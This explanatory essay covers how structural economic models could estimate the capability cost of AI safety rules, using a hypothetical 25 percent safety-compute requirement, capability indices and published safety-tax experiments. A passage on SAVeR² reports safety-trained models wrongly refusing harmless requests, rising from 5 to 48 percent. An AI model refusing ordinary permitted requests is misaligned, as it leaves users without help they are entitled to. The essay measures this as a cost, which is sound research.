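# Estimating the capability cost of AI safety rules with structural economic models

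## What a structural model is and why a safety rule calls for one

A structural model is a set of equations that describe what people or firms want, what they can do and how they choose. Economists fit such a model to past behaviour and then solve it under conditions that have never occurred, such as a new tax or a merger of two current competitors. The method goes back to the 1940s, when economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group then based at the University of Chicago, wanted to combine economic theory with statistics.

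Governments are considering rules that require AI developers to take safety measures. A developer that follows such a rule may build less capable AI than it otherwise would, and that loss is the rule's capability cost. A structural model is one way to estimate the loss before the rule exists.

One possible safety rule would require every frontier developer to spend at least 25 percent of its compute on safety research and to publish the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a rule of this kind, but none has ever been in force. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Compute is the computing work that goes into training, studying and running AI models, or the chips that do that work. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers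 and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Who wants the figure

Regulators have a formal reason to want such an estimate. Federal agencies in the United States must weigh the costs and benefits of their largest regulations, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews the result. For an AI safety rule, any good the rule stops AI from doing counts as a cost, and any harm it prevents counts as a benefit. In practice, many of these analyses are a few pages of discussion with almost no numbers, and agencies sometimes write them after settling on the rule. Judges seldom examine the substance. When they do, they mostly ask whether the agency gave a reason for each choice of model or assumption, though American courts have been growing less deferential to agencies. An estimate for the 25 percent rule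 could therefore be quite rough and still be usable, as long as someone could defend the method.

Legislators face the question earlier, before the percentage is set. A member of Congress choosing between a floor of 10 percent and one of 25 percent would want to know how much the extra 15 points would reduce capability. Such a choice is plausible. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a single week in June 2026 that brought a White House executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the House. A month later, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Developers also want the figure, to plan their chip purchases and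 to argue about the rule.

### Where a developer's compute goes

How much capability the developer loses under the rule depends on how it used the compute before. A frontier developer uses compute in roughly four ways. Training produces new models. Research consists of experiments with new methods, many of which never reach a product. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities and studying why they misbehave. Inference is running finished models to answer customers' requests.

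The boundaries between these uses are unclear and change over time. When governments first wrote compute thresholds into AI rules, the usual view was that about 99 percent of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, observers thought that later stages of training took 10 to 20 percent. They also list questions that a law would have to answer before anyone could count training compute, such as whether to include the compute that generates artificial training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a failed run restarts from a saved point. They discuss laws that apply only to models above a compute threshold, but a rule about shares of compute has the same problem. For example, if a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, a quarter of all its compute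 is 25 units, while a quarter of what remains after serving customers is 10.

Suppose next that the rule counts everything and that the developer already gives 5 of its 100 units to safety research. If it cannot get more chips, it has to take 20 units from the other 95, a cut of about 21 percent, and lose capability or customers. If it can buy chips, it can keep the other 95 units as they are and pay for about 27 more units of safety compute, which brings safety to a quarter of the total. A real developer would probably do some of each, and the capability cost depends on the mix it chooses.

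### Why past data cannot supply the answer directly

The most direct way to find out what a rule does is to observe its effects. A reduced-form estimate is a measured relation between outcomes and conditions that does not model the choices behind it. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes the common aim of such estimates as measuring the effect of an existing programme by comparing people in it with a similar group outside it. Done well, with random assignment, this comparison needs very few assumptions. But it needs a group in the programme, and no developer has ever worked under a 25 percent floor.

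Comparing developers that spend different shares of their compute on safety could mislead an analyst, because developers choose those shares themselves. A well-funded company might do more safety research and also build better models, which would make safety research appear to raise capability. Even without this bias, the comparison would cover only the shares that developers have chosen, which may be far from 25 percent.

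Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, considers forecasting the effects of a policy nobody has experienced the most ambitious problem in policy evaluation, harder than evaluating an existing policy or predicting its effects in a new setting. He adds that policy analysts face this problem daily, and that structural methods address it but comparisons of treated and untreated groups do not.

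In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak used the example of a taxed firm to explain why a change in policy can call for a structural model. The firm wants to choose the output that earns the most profit. As long as the tax stays the same, it can look up which past output earned the most, without knowing why. Once the tax changes, that record can mislead, and the firm has to know the demand for its product and its costs separately.

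The table shows how this happens for two firms that pay a 20 percent tax on their sales. Firm A has low costs and customers who will not pay very much. Firm B has higher costs, and its customers will pay more. Here q is the number of units a firm sells.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which it can sell q units | 100 − q | 120 − q |
| Cost of making one unit | 16 | 32 |
| Profit with a 20 percent tax | 64q − 0.8q² | 64q − 0.8q² |
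| Best output (and profit) | 40 (1,280) | 40 (1,280) |
| Profit with a 50 percent tax | 34q − 0.5q² | 28q − 0.5q² |
| Best output (and profit) | 34 (578) | 28 (392) |

Under the old tax the two firms earn the same profit at every level of output, so no amount of data on output and profit could tell them apart. Under the new tax firm A cuts its output by 15 percent and firm B by 30 percent. To predict this difference, we would need data on prices or costs and a model of how the two combine.

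Developers' past results resemble that record of profits because they come from a time when each developer divided its compute as it liked. Two companies could have the same history of compute used and capability gained, even if only one of them could make up for lost experiments by hiring more researchers. The 25 percent rule would then reduce their capability by different amounts, and no one could predict the difference from that history alone.

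### What the structure adds

The calculation works only if the demand and cost equations stay put when the tax changes. Guido Imbens spells out this condition for a whole market in *Instrumental Variables* (2014). Buyers and sellers may respond to a tax through the price, but the amounts they would buy or sell at any given price must not change. If that holds, the economist finds the new price by solving one equation,

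Qᵈ(P × (1 + r)) = Qˢ(P),

where r is the tax rate, P is the price that sellers keep, and Qᵈ and Qˢ are the quantities that buyers demand and sellers supply. A plain regression of past quantities on past prices says little about the tax, because it mixes the two curves together. Numbers that stay the same when the rule changes are called policy-invariant parameters, and whether such numbers exist is the issue behind the Lucas critique, the argument that people change how they decide when policy changes.

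We can learn about a world with a rule from data on a world without one. Heckman gives an example from research on college attendance. In the model, a person goes to college if the extra earnings exceed the cost. The model subtracts cost from earnings, so a $1,000 fall in tuition should affect attendance as much as a $1,000 rise in what college is worth to people. An economist who has seen how attendance responds to tuition can then predict how it would respond to higher returns, even if returns have never varied.

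The same approach might work for compute. If safety research were worth nothing to the developer, the 25 percent rule would force it to buy one unit of safety compute for every three units it used for anything else, in effect making compute for its own purposes a third more expensive. Chip prices vary, so a model estimated on how developers respond to them could help predict the rule's effects. The comparison is weaker if safety research also makes models more useful, or if a developer profits from what its rivals publish, because the rule then acts like a smaller price rise. The comparison fails if developers cannot get more chips at any price.

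An economist can build a structural model without assuming that companies are perfectly rational. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, quotes Marschak's definition of a structure as a set of relations describing human behaviour, institutions and technology, together with the probabilities of the random disturbances, and points out that the definition does not mention rationality. A model of AI developers could include managers who care more about being first than about profit.

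Some questions don't need a full model. Marschak also saw that many decisions depend only on some combination of the parameters, which is often much easier to estimate than the parameters themselves. Heckman gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the principle that one should estimate only what the decision requires. Suppose the government kept the 20 percent tax on the two firms in the table and added a flat charge of 16 on every unit. The new profit is the old profit minus 16q, so anyone can work it out from the old record without knowing the firms' costs. Both firms would cut output to 30. For the 25 percent rule, a legislator who asks only how far the rule would set back the next generation of models needs to know how compute and staff produce capability, and how a developer would rearrange them. What customers would pay for a better model matters to her only so far as it affects that rearrangement,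 but it matters a great deal if she asks what the rule would cost the public.

### The four steps of a structural study

In a structural study, researchers first write down the choices being modeled and the constraints on them. They then estimate the model's parameters, solve it under the new rule and compare the result with a baseline. *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?* (Blundell, 2017) describes a study by Blundell and three colleagues of British women's working lives that shows what each step involves.

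In the model, women first choose how much schooling to get. Later they choose whether to work part-time, full-time or not at all, and how much to spend. Wages, taxes, benefits, childcare costs and limits on borrowing constrain them. In a similar model, a frontier developer would choose how much compute to buy, how many people to hire and how to divide the compute among training, research, safety work and customers. Its budget and the supply of chips would constrain it, and the 25 percent rule would add the constraint that safety compute must be at least a quarter of the total.

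To estimate the parameters, Blundell and his colleagues searched for values that made the simulated lives resemble the recorded ones. They had good data for this, because British governments changed taxes, tax credits and benefits repeatedly over two decades and surveys followed the same women through the changes. Much of the work in such studies comes before estimation, in finding out which choices people actually adjust, what incentives they face and how well they understand the rules.

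Solving a structural model under a new rule means recomputing everyone's choices, which can reveal effects that a short trial would miss. In the British model, more generous tax credits slightly change how much schooling women get, which undoes some of the gain in employment. A developer under the 25 percent rule might likewise respond over several years, by signing larger chip contracts or looking for research methods that need less compute.

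The last step compares two solutions of the same model, one with the rule and one without. Last year's data can't serve as the baseline because AI improves quickly with or without the rule. A developer could obey the rule and release a much better AI system the next year, but that system could still be far less capable than it would have been without the rule.

Structural models rely on assumptions to do all this. Todd and Wolpin, who favour structural work, concede that it almost always uses mathematical forms chosen partly for ease of computation. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the method's empirical record "at best, mixed".

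The second step is difficult for AI because developers now publish less of the information an outside economist would need. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, notes that OpenAI described the design, training and data of its model GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published measurements in 2022 of how capability grows with training compute and data. The post asks companies to resume publishing such details so that outsiders can model where AI research is heading. Without such data, an economist can still calibrate the model, which means setting its numbers by assumption or to match chosen targets instead of estimating them statistically. A calibrated model can produce a capability cost that looks just as precise as one from an estimated model, so anyone who uses the figure needs to check where the model's numbers came from.

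## What "capability cost" can mean

"Capability cost" can mean at least four things, and a rule can have a large cost in one sense and none in another. The table names each sense.

| Name | What the analyst compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method cost | One model with and without a safety measure, made by the same method from the same inputs | How much does this safety measure take away from a model? |
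| Adjusted cost | One developer's AI with and without the rule, once the developer has found its cheapest way to comply | How far would the rule set this company back? |
| Industry cost | All developers' AI with and without the rule, once rivals have responded | How much capability would the public go without? |
| Delay | The dates on which a given capability arrives with and without the rule | How much longer would everyone wait? |

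### How the four costs come apart

AI researchers mostly study the fixed-method cost, which they call the safety tax or alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards.

The 25 percent rule also has a fixed-method cost. Assume that the developer that already gives 5 of its 100 units of compute to safety research uses the other 95, its capability compute, to make its models more capable. The rule cuts this capability compute from 95 units to 75, and that 21 percent cut is the fixed-method cost.

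But the developer will look for something cheaper. If it buys 12 more units, it must put 28 toward safety and has 84 left, so it loses only 12 percent. Adjustment usually shrinks the capability cost, but not always, because the developer is trying to save money and may accept losing some capability. For example, a rule might require it to screen every answer with a second AI system. Screening need not change what the model can do, so the fixed-method cost may be zero. But if screening makes each answer more expensive, the developer may switch its customers to a smaller model, which makes the adjusted cost positive.

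The industry cost can be larger or smaller than one company expects. If every developer tries to buy 12 more units and the chip makers have none to spare, the price of chips rises and the average developer is back at a loss of 21 percent. If the rule binds only one developer, its rivals may buy the chips it gives up and take its customers, and the best AI on the market may hardly change.

The industry cost can be negative. The 25 percent rule makes developers publish their safety research, and some of that research would probably help them build better models. If it let everyone train equally good models with 21 percent less compute, the industry would lose nothing, and a larger saving would make the cost negative. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes this effect of safety research on capability in its model of a fund for alignment research. The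 fund's contribution to capability is proportional to ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the funded work tracks general capability.

Delay can differ from all of these. If developers must hold each finished model for three months of outside testing, its capabilities don't change, but customers get it three months later. A rule that bans one dangerous ability outright delays that ability indefinitely, even though the model's average score may barely change.

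Earlier writers classified the safety tax by what the developer gives up. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates lost performance, the effort and expense of alignment work, and the time it adds before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date. Its author expected that training AI to have human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but poorly on date. Both classifications compare a single AI system with a less safe alternative. A government rule changes what many developers do at once, so the industry cost needs to be estimated as well.

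### Units and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst also has to choose a unit. The simplest is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks marked from 0 to 100 percent. A benchmark can measure a loss of capability only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and few benchmarks stay in that range for more than a year or two.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks to get around this. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

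score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

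The same change in ECI can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty D of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues leave speed and price out of the index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, explains that when a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of effort, the index takes the best one. A screening requirement that made every answer slower and more expensive could therefore leave the ECI unchanged. The distances on the scale also depend on the assumed S-curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep nearly the same ranking, but widen or narrow the gap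 between two models.

### From compute to months

Compute is a convenient unit because a developer can measure it before training anything. To turn a loss of compute into a delay, one needs to know how fast compute grows. Suppose a developer loses 25 percent of its capability compute, as it would under the 25 percent rule if it had done no safety research before. It has 0.75 of what it would have had, and getting back to 1 takes

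log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 doublings.

If compute doubles every six months, this loss is equivalent to a delay of about 2.5 months. If it doubles once a year, the delay is about five months.

This is the delay in reaching a given amount of compute. The delay in reaching a given capability is shorter, because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by about 0.168 units on their original scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Losing 25 percent of training compute therefore lowers capability by 0.168 × ln(1/0.75), or 0.048 units. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the developer would need about one month to make up the difference.

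The one-month figure is uncertain. It relies on 0.168, an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models whose individual values range from 0.12 to 0.20, and nobody knows whether that average holds for today's frontier models. The calculation also assumes that methods improve as fast under the rule as without it. Developers need compute for experiments to find better methods, so a rule that reduced this compute would probably slow that improvement.

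A slowdown matters more than a one-time loss because the delay it causes keeps growing. If the rule stretched the doubling time of compute from six months to seven, the developer would be four months late in reaching the compute it would otherwise have had after two years, and eight months late after four.

The next table expresses the one-time loss of 25 percent in several units. The ECI figure comes from aligning the two scales at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which makes one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equal to about 24 ECI points. Task length is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts, a measure introduced by the research organisation METR. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with capability.

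| Unit | Loss from 25 percent less capability compute |
|---|---|
| Time to reach the same compute | 2.5 months |
| Time to reach the same capability | about 1 month |
| ECI | about 1.2 points |
| ARC-AGI score, for a model at ECI 145.4 | about 6 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI score, for a model at ECI 162.5 | about 0.7 percentage points |
| WeirdML score, for a model at ECI 145.4 | about 2 percentage points |
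| WeirdML score, for a model at ECI 162.5 | about 1.5 percentage points |
| Task length | about 16 percent shorter |

The weaker model loses more on ARC-AGI. A model at 162.5, the score of Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, loses more on WeirdML because it already solves nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles. Someone who wanted the rule to look harmless could therefore choose the benchmark that shows the smaller loss.

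The loss of 1.2 ECI points is also smaller than the error in the index. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An analyst who compared the ECI scores of two frontier models, one trained under the rule and one trained without it, could easily miss the loss of a quarter of the compute.

A rule's cost in money can be measured for the developer or for users. If a developer buys enough chips to comply without cutting anything else, its capability cost is zero and it pays only for the chips. For users, the cost is what they would pay for the lost capability, which economists can try to infer from demand. The choice of capability index may hardly affect such estimates. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast progress at the frontier erodes demand for an unchanged model, and the rate changed by only three percent when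 the ECI replaced the study's own index. The two indexes correlate at 0.95, and neither is a single test that models can max out.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

A loss of compute can fade away on one measure and persist on another, even when both describe the same skill. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when each happens. They compared a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so the compute available to each grows exponentially in effect, but at different rates. Write P(C) for the score that compute C achieves on some measure. If b is the frontier developer's yearly growth factor and a the other's, the gap after t years is

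P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

This gap shrinks to zero on any bounded measure, because both developers approach the same ceiling. On an unbounded measure, it does so only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. The proof also assumes that P grows fairly regularly.

The 25 percent rule opens a milder gap than this because it removes a constant share of compute. The loss is then the same every year on a measure that rises in step with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does. It shrinks on a measure that rises more slowly, such as a bounded test score, and grows on one that rises as a power of compute, as task length seems to. A 16 percent cut in task length takes about ten minutes off a one-hour task and more than six hours off a forty-hour one.

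The size of a capability loss depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a relative change in errors. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer with 25 percent less compute gets about 4.5 percent more errors. A model that would have failed 10 percent of its tasks fails 10.45 percent, and a later model that would have failed 1 percent fails 1.045 percent. The loss in percentage points is nine tenths smaller for the later model, but a company that has to clean up after each failure still has 4.5 percent more of them.

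These conversions can also give different results. In a simple model that Fogelson and colleagues describe, a long task consists of many steps that must all succeed, so the length of task an AI can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If errors per step also rise by 4.5 percent, that length falls by about 4 percent, a quarter of the 16 percent in the table. The table's figure comes from a line fitted across real AI models, which differ in much besides compute, and that may explain part of the gap.

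The right measure depends on what people want the AI for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one software engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, and another who wants to hand over the longest possible task. The first engineer will eventually be content with a cheap model, while the second will always want more compute. Anyone who wants a chess program only to beat humans is already in the first engineer's position, since a cheap phone can run one that defeats the world champion.

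Sometimes only a model's rank matters, as when a government awards a contract to the best-performing model. If the 25 percent rule took the same share of compute from every developer, the ranking might not change, in which case no developer would lose a contract because of the rule. If the rule applied only to the leading developer, that company could lose the contract after even a tiny loss of capability.

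Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, on bounded measures, limits on compute delay a capability but do not prevent it permanently. The effect on such a capability is better measured in months of delay than in points. They caution that convergence can take a long time and that the gap usually widens before it closes, so a legislator concerned with the next three years might see only the widening.

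### Young's geometric model

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives the fixed-method cost an exact mathematical form. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which one can picture as positions in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and another to some capability, such as arithmetic. Safety training shifts the model's position by a distance of at most B. The safety gain ΔS is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is how far it goes in the capability direction. If α is the angle between the two directions, the most safety available for a given change in capability is

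ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Take B = 1. At an angle of 120 degrees, safety and capability partly oppose each other. At 60 degrees they partly agree.

| Capability change | Most safety at 120° | Most safety at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At 120 degrees, the developer can gain 0.87 of safety without losing any capability. Reaching the maximum of 1 requires losing 0.5 of capability. The first half of that loss adds about 0.10 of safety, and the second half adds only 0.04. At 60 degrees, by contrast, maximizing safety also raises capability by 0.5.

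Young measures the conflict with a tax rate τ, the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With a single capability, τ is cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees because squaring removes the sign. Young's claim that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability when τ = 1 holds at 180 degrees, where the formula reduces to ΔS = −ΔC. But τ is also 1 at 0 degrees, where ΔS = ΔC and safety and capability rise together.

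The paper's second version, from March 2026, has the same problem. It still defines τ as a square and describes τ = 1 as a forced loss, even though it contains a result on "negative tax", which shows that a gain in capability can add to safety when the two directions agree.

The missing sign matters because Young wants to calculate τ for each task before safety training to predict which tasks will suffer most. Suppose the safety direction has a projection of −0.3 on arithmetic and +0.5 on translation. The tax rates are 0.09 and 0.25, which implies that translation will suffer more. But a shift straight towards safety would improve translation and harm arithmetic. Using the signed projection instead of its square would correct the prediction. The square is still enough to calculate the safety available with no change in capability, which is B√(1 − τ) whichever way the directions point.

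Young also predicts that some of the overlap between safety and capability will disappear as models get larger, because larger models have more room to keep unrelated skills apart. The overlap should shrink for arithmetic and translation but not for persuasive writing and chemistry, where the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful ends. This prediction is testable, but the paper does not test it. The geometry is consistent with several earlier experiments, but Young does not count them as evidence because any model with an adjustable trade-off would also be consistent with them.

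Young's model has no developer who makes choices. It takes as given how far to shift the AI model, which training method to use and which capabilities to protect. This omission can change the answer. Suppose a rule demands a safety gain of 0.9 at an angle of 120 degrees. The developer loses about 0.07 of capability if B is fixed at 1, but none if it can raise B to 1.04. An economist could use Young's curve as one constraint in a structural model, but would still need to find out what a larger B costs the developer and when the developer would choose to raise it.

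## What direct comparisons of models show

An AI developer can copy a model, apply a safety measure to one copy and give both copies the same tests. Nothing else differs between the copies, so any gap in their scores beyond random noise comes from the safety measure. That gap is the fixed-method cost. An economist studying a job-training programme can't make this kind of comparison, because the same worker is never seen both with and without the training. Estimating the fixed-method cost requires no assumptions about what developers want or how they choose, but the result holds only for one method, one model and one date.

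The quality of the comparison depends on when the developer applies the safety measure. If it teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, it still has the original model to compare against. If it screens requests while the model runs, it can test the same model with the screening off. But if it changes the pretraining data, it has to train two models from scratch, which roughly doubles the training cost and adds chance differences between the runs to the result.

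### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Canale (2026) recounts in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that training on human feedback lowered the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) on some public language tests, and that mixing in more pretraining greatly reduced the drop. Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced such drops by averaging a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from before and after alignment.

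Recent experiments on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have found much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. Each response in one dataset, DirectRefusal, is a short stock thought followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contain long reasoning before the answer. They tested the copies on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

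| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues write the losses of accuracy as 7.09% and 30.91%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, SafeChain cost the model 11 percent of its accuracy and DirectRefusal cost it 49 percent, which left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Harmful answers fell by 29.6 and 59.6 points. (The paper's text gives 29.1 for the first, which doesn't match its own scores.)

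The smaller loss depends on very few questions. AIME has 30 problems, and the SafeChain copy solved three fewer than the original. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those three problems account for 3.3 of the 7.09 points.

The capability loss also varied among models that started from the same base. SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by one point, or two questions out of 198. It lowered the score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, by eight points without reducing harmful answers, which rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

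DirectRefusal and SafeChain improved safety by different amounts, so a regulator can't use these figures to determine which sacrifices less capability for the same safety gain. Canale proposes measuring the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target, which is closer to what a rule would require. Huang and colleagues also used very simple methods. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips, and a frontier developer with a legal duty would presumably put in more effort.

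### Cheaper ways to reach the same safety

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the wording of the safety data caused much of the capability loss. This data usually contains reasoning written by people or another model, and training on it pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning. Their method leaves the training itself unchanged but first has the target model rewrite each example in its own words. If the model rambles or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original example.

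They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, with DirectRefusal and two other datasets.

| Safety training | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 40.0 |
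| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 39.9 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with DirectRefusal, but the model became a little easier to trick. On a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, 91.2 percent of its responses were safe instead of 98.8 percent.

When several methods have been tested on one model, an economist can start to estimate an adjusted cost. If a rule capped harmful answers on this test at 5 percent, a developer choosing from the table would use the rewritten DirectRefusal data and lose 9.1 points of accuracy. Without the rewriting method, the developer would lose 39.3 points. A cap of 1.5 percent would also mean losing 39.3 points, because only the original DirectRefusal data meet it. The jump from 9.1 to 39.3 points under the stricter cap depends on a difference of seven harmful answers in 1,000, so it is weak evidence.

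Another approach changes the rewards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the scores they get. A second AI model scores, among other things, whether the reasoning checks a request for harm and whether the final answer agrees with that reasoning. Each training step combines a push towards safety, g_s, with a push towards better reasoning, g_r. When the two conflict, the method replaces g_s with

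g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative if the pushes point in opposing directions. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the new safety push is (0, 0.8), which no longer works against reasoning. This is much like the free gain in Young's geometric model, where safety rises with no change in capability, although here the guarantee is only approximate and weakens as the steps get larger.

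Any losses were small. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, far more than the models in most of these experiments. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

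These averages leave out some of the losses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, but small gains on other tests nearly offset this in the average. Before safety training, the same model wrongly refused about 5 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the training it refused 48 percent, and adding harmless examples to the training lowered this only to 22 percent. A mathematics test can't detect these refusals because its problems don't sound dangerous.

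The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety on capability, because Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems into the safety training and gave the original model no such extra training. When they left these problems out at 7 billion weights, the score on one mathematics test was 90.6 instead of 93.1. To correct for this, they would have to train the comparison copy on the same problems.

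Some of the loss may be avoidable with no further training at all. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the weights of models from before and after alignment. In its simplest form, the merged model has the weights

(1 − λ) × (weights before) + λ × (weights after),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4 percent before alignment and 39.8 after. The 27-billion version scored 49.4 and 47.8. At both sizes the best mixture beat the aligned model by more than four points, which puts it above both parents. The mixtures also regained some of the "calibration" in the paper's title, which here means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

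The best mixture's lead is probably slightly overstated, because it was the best of several on the same test, but Hu and colleagues report that an equal mix also works well across tests. A more serious problem is that "alignment" in their experiments covers everything developers do after pretraining, including teaching a model to follow instructions. Toxic output also rises as the mixture contains more of the original model. To conclude that merging reduces the capability lost to a safety requirement, someone would have to compare mixtures at the same level of safety.

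### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) about the subject, though they could use such information when it was in the prompt.

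Filtering itself took less than 1 percent of the training compute. If compute doubles every six months, losing 1 percent of it means a delay of less than three days.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After filtering, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which removed about a third of the model's accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. The choice of filter mattered a great deal. A version that added the classifier that had done best at spotting harmful documents in advance slightly raised the score on the dangerous questions.

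Both experiments trained the filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of text. To make up for the text they removed, O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text, and Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. A developer that had already used all the good text it could find might lose more from filtering.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the loss in compute. They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed single tokens instead of whole documents. They then looked for the amount of compute at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the answer was one 7,000th of the compute that the filtered model had used. With a filter on whole documents it was about one 30th. At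 one doubling every six months, a factor of 7,000 is

log₂(7,000) = 12.8 doublings,

or more than six years of growth in compute. The filtered models did slightly worse in biology, which borders on medicine, and no worse in other subjects.

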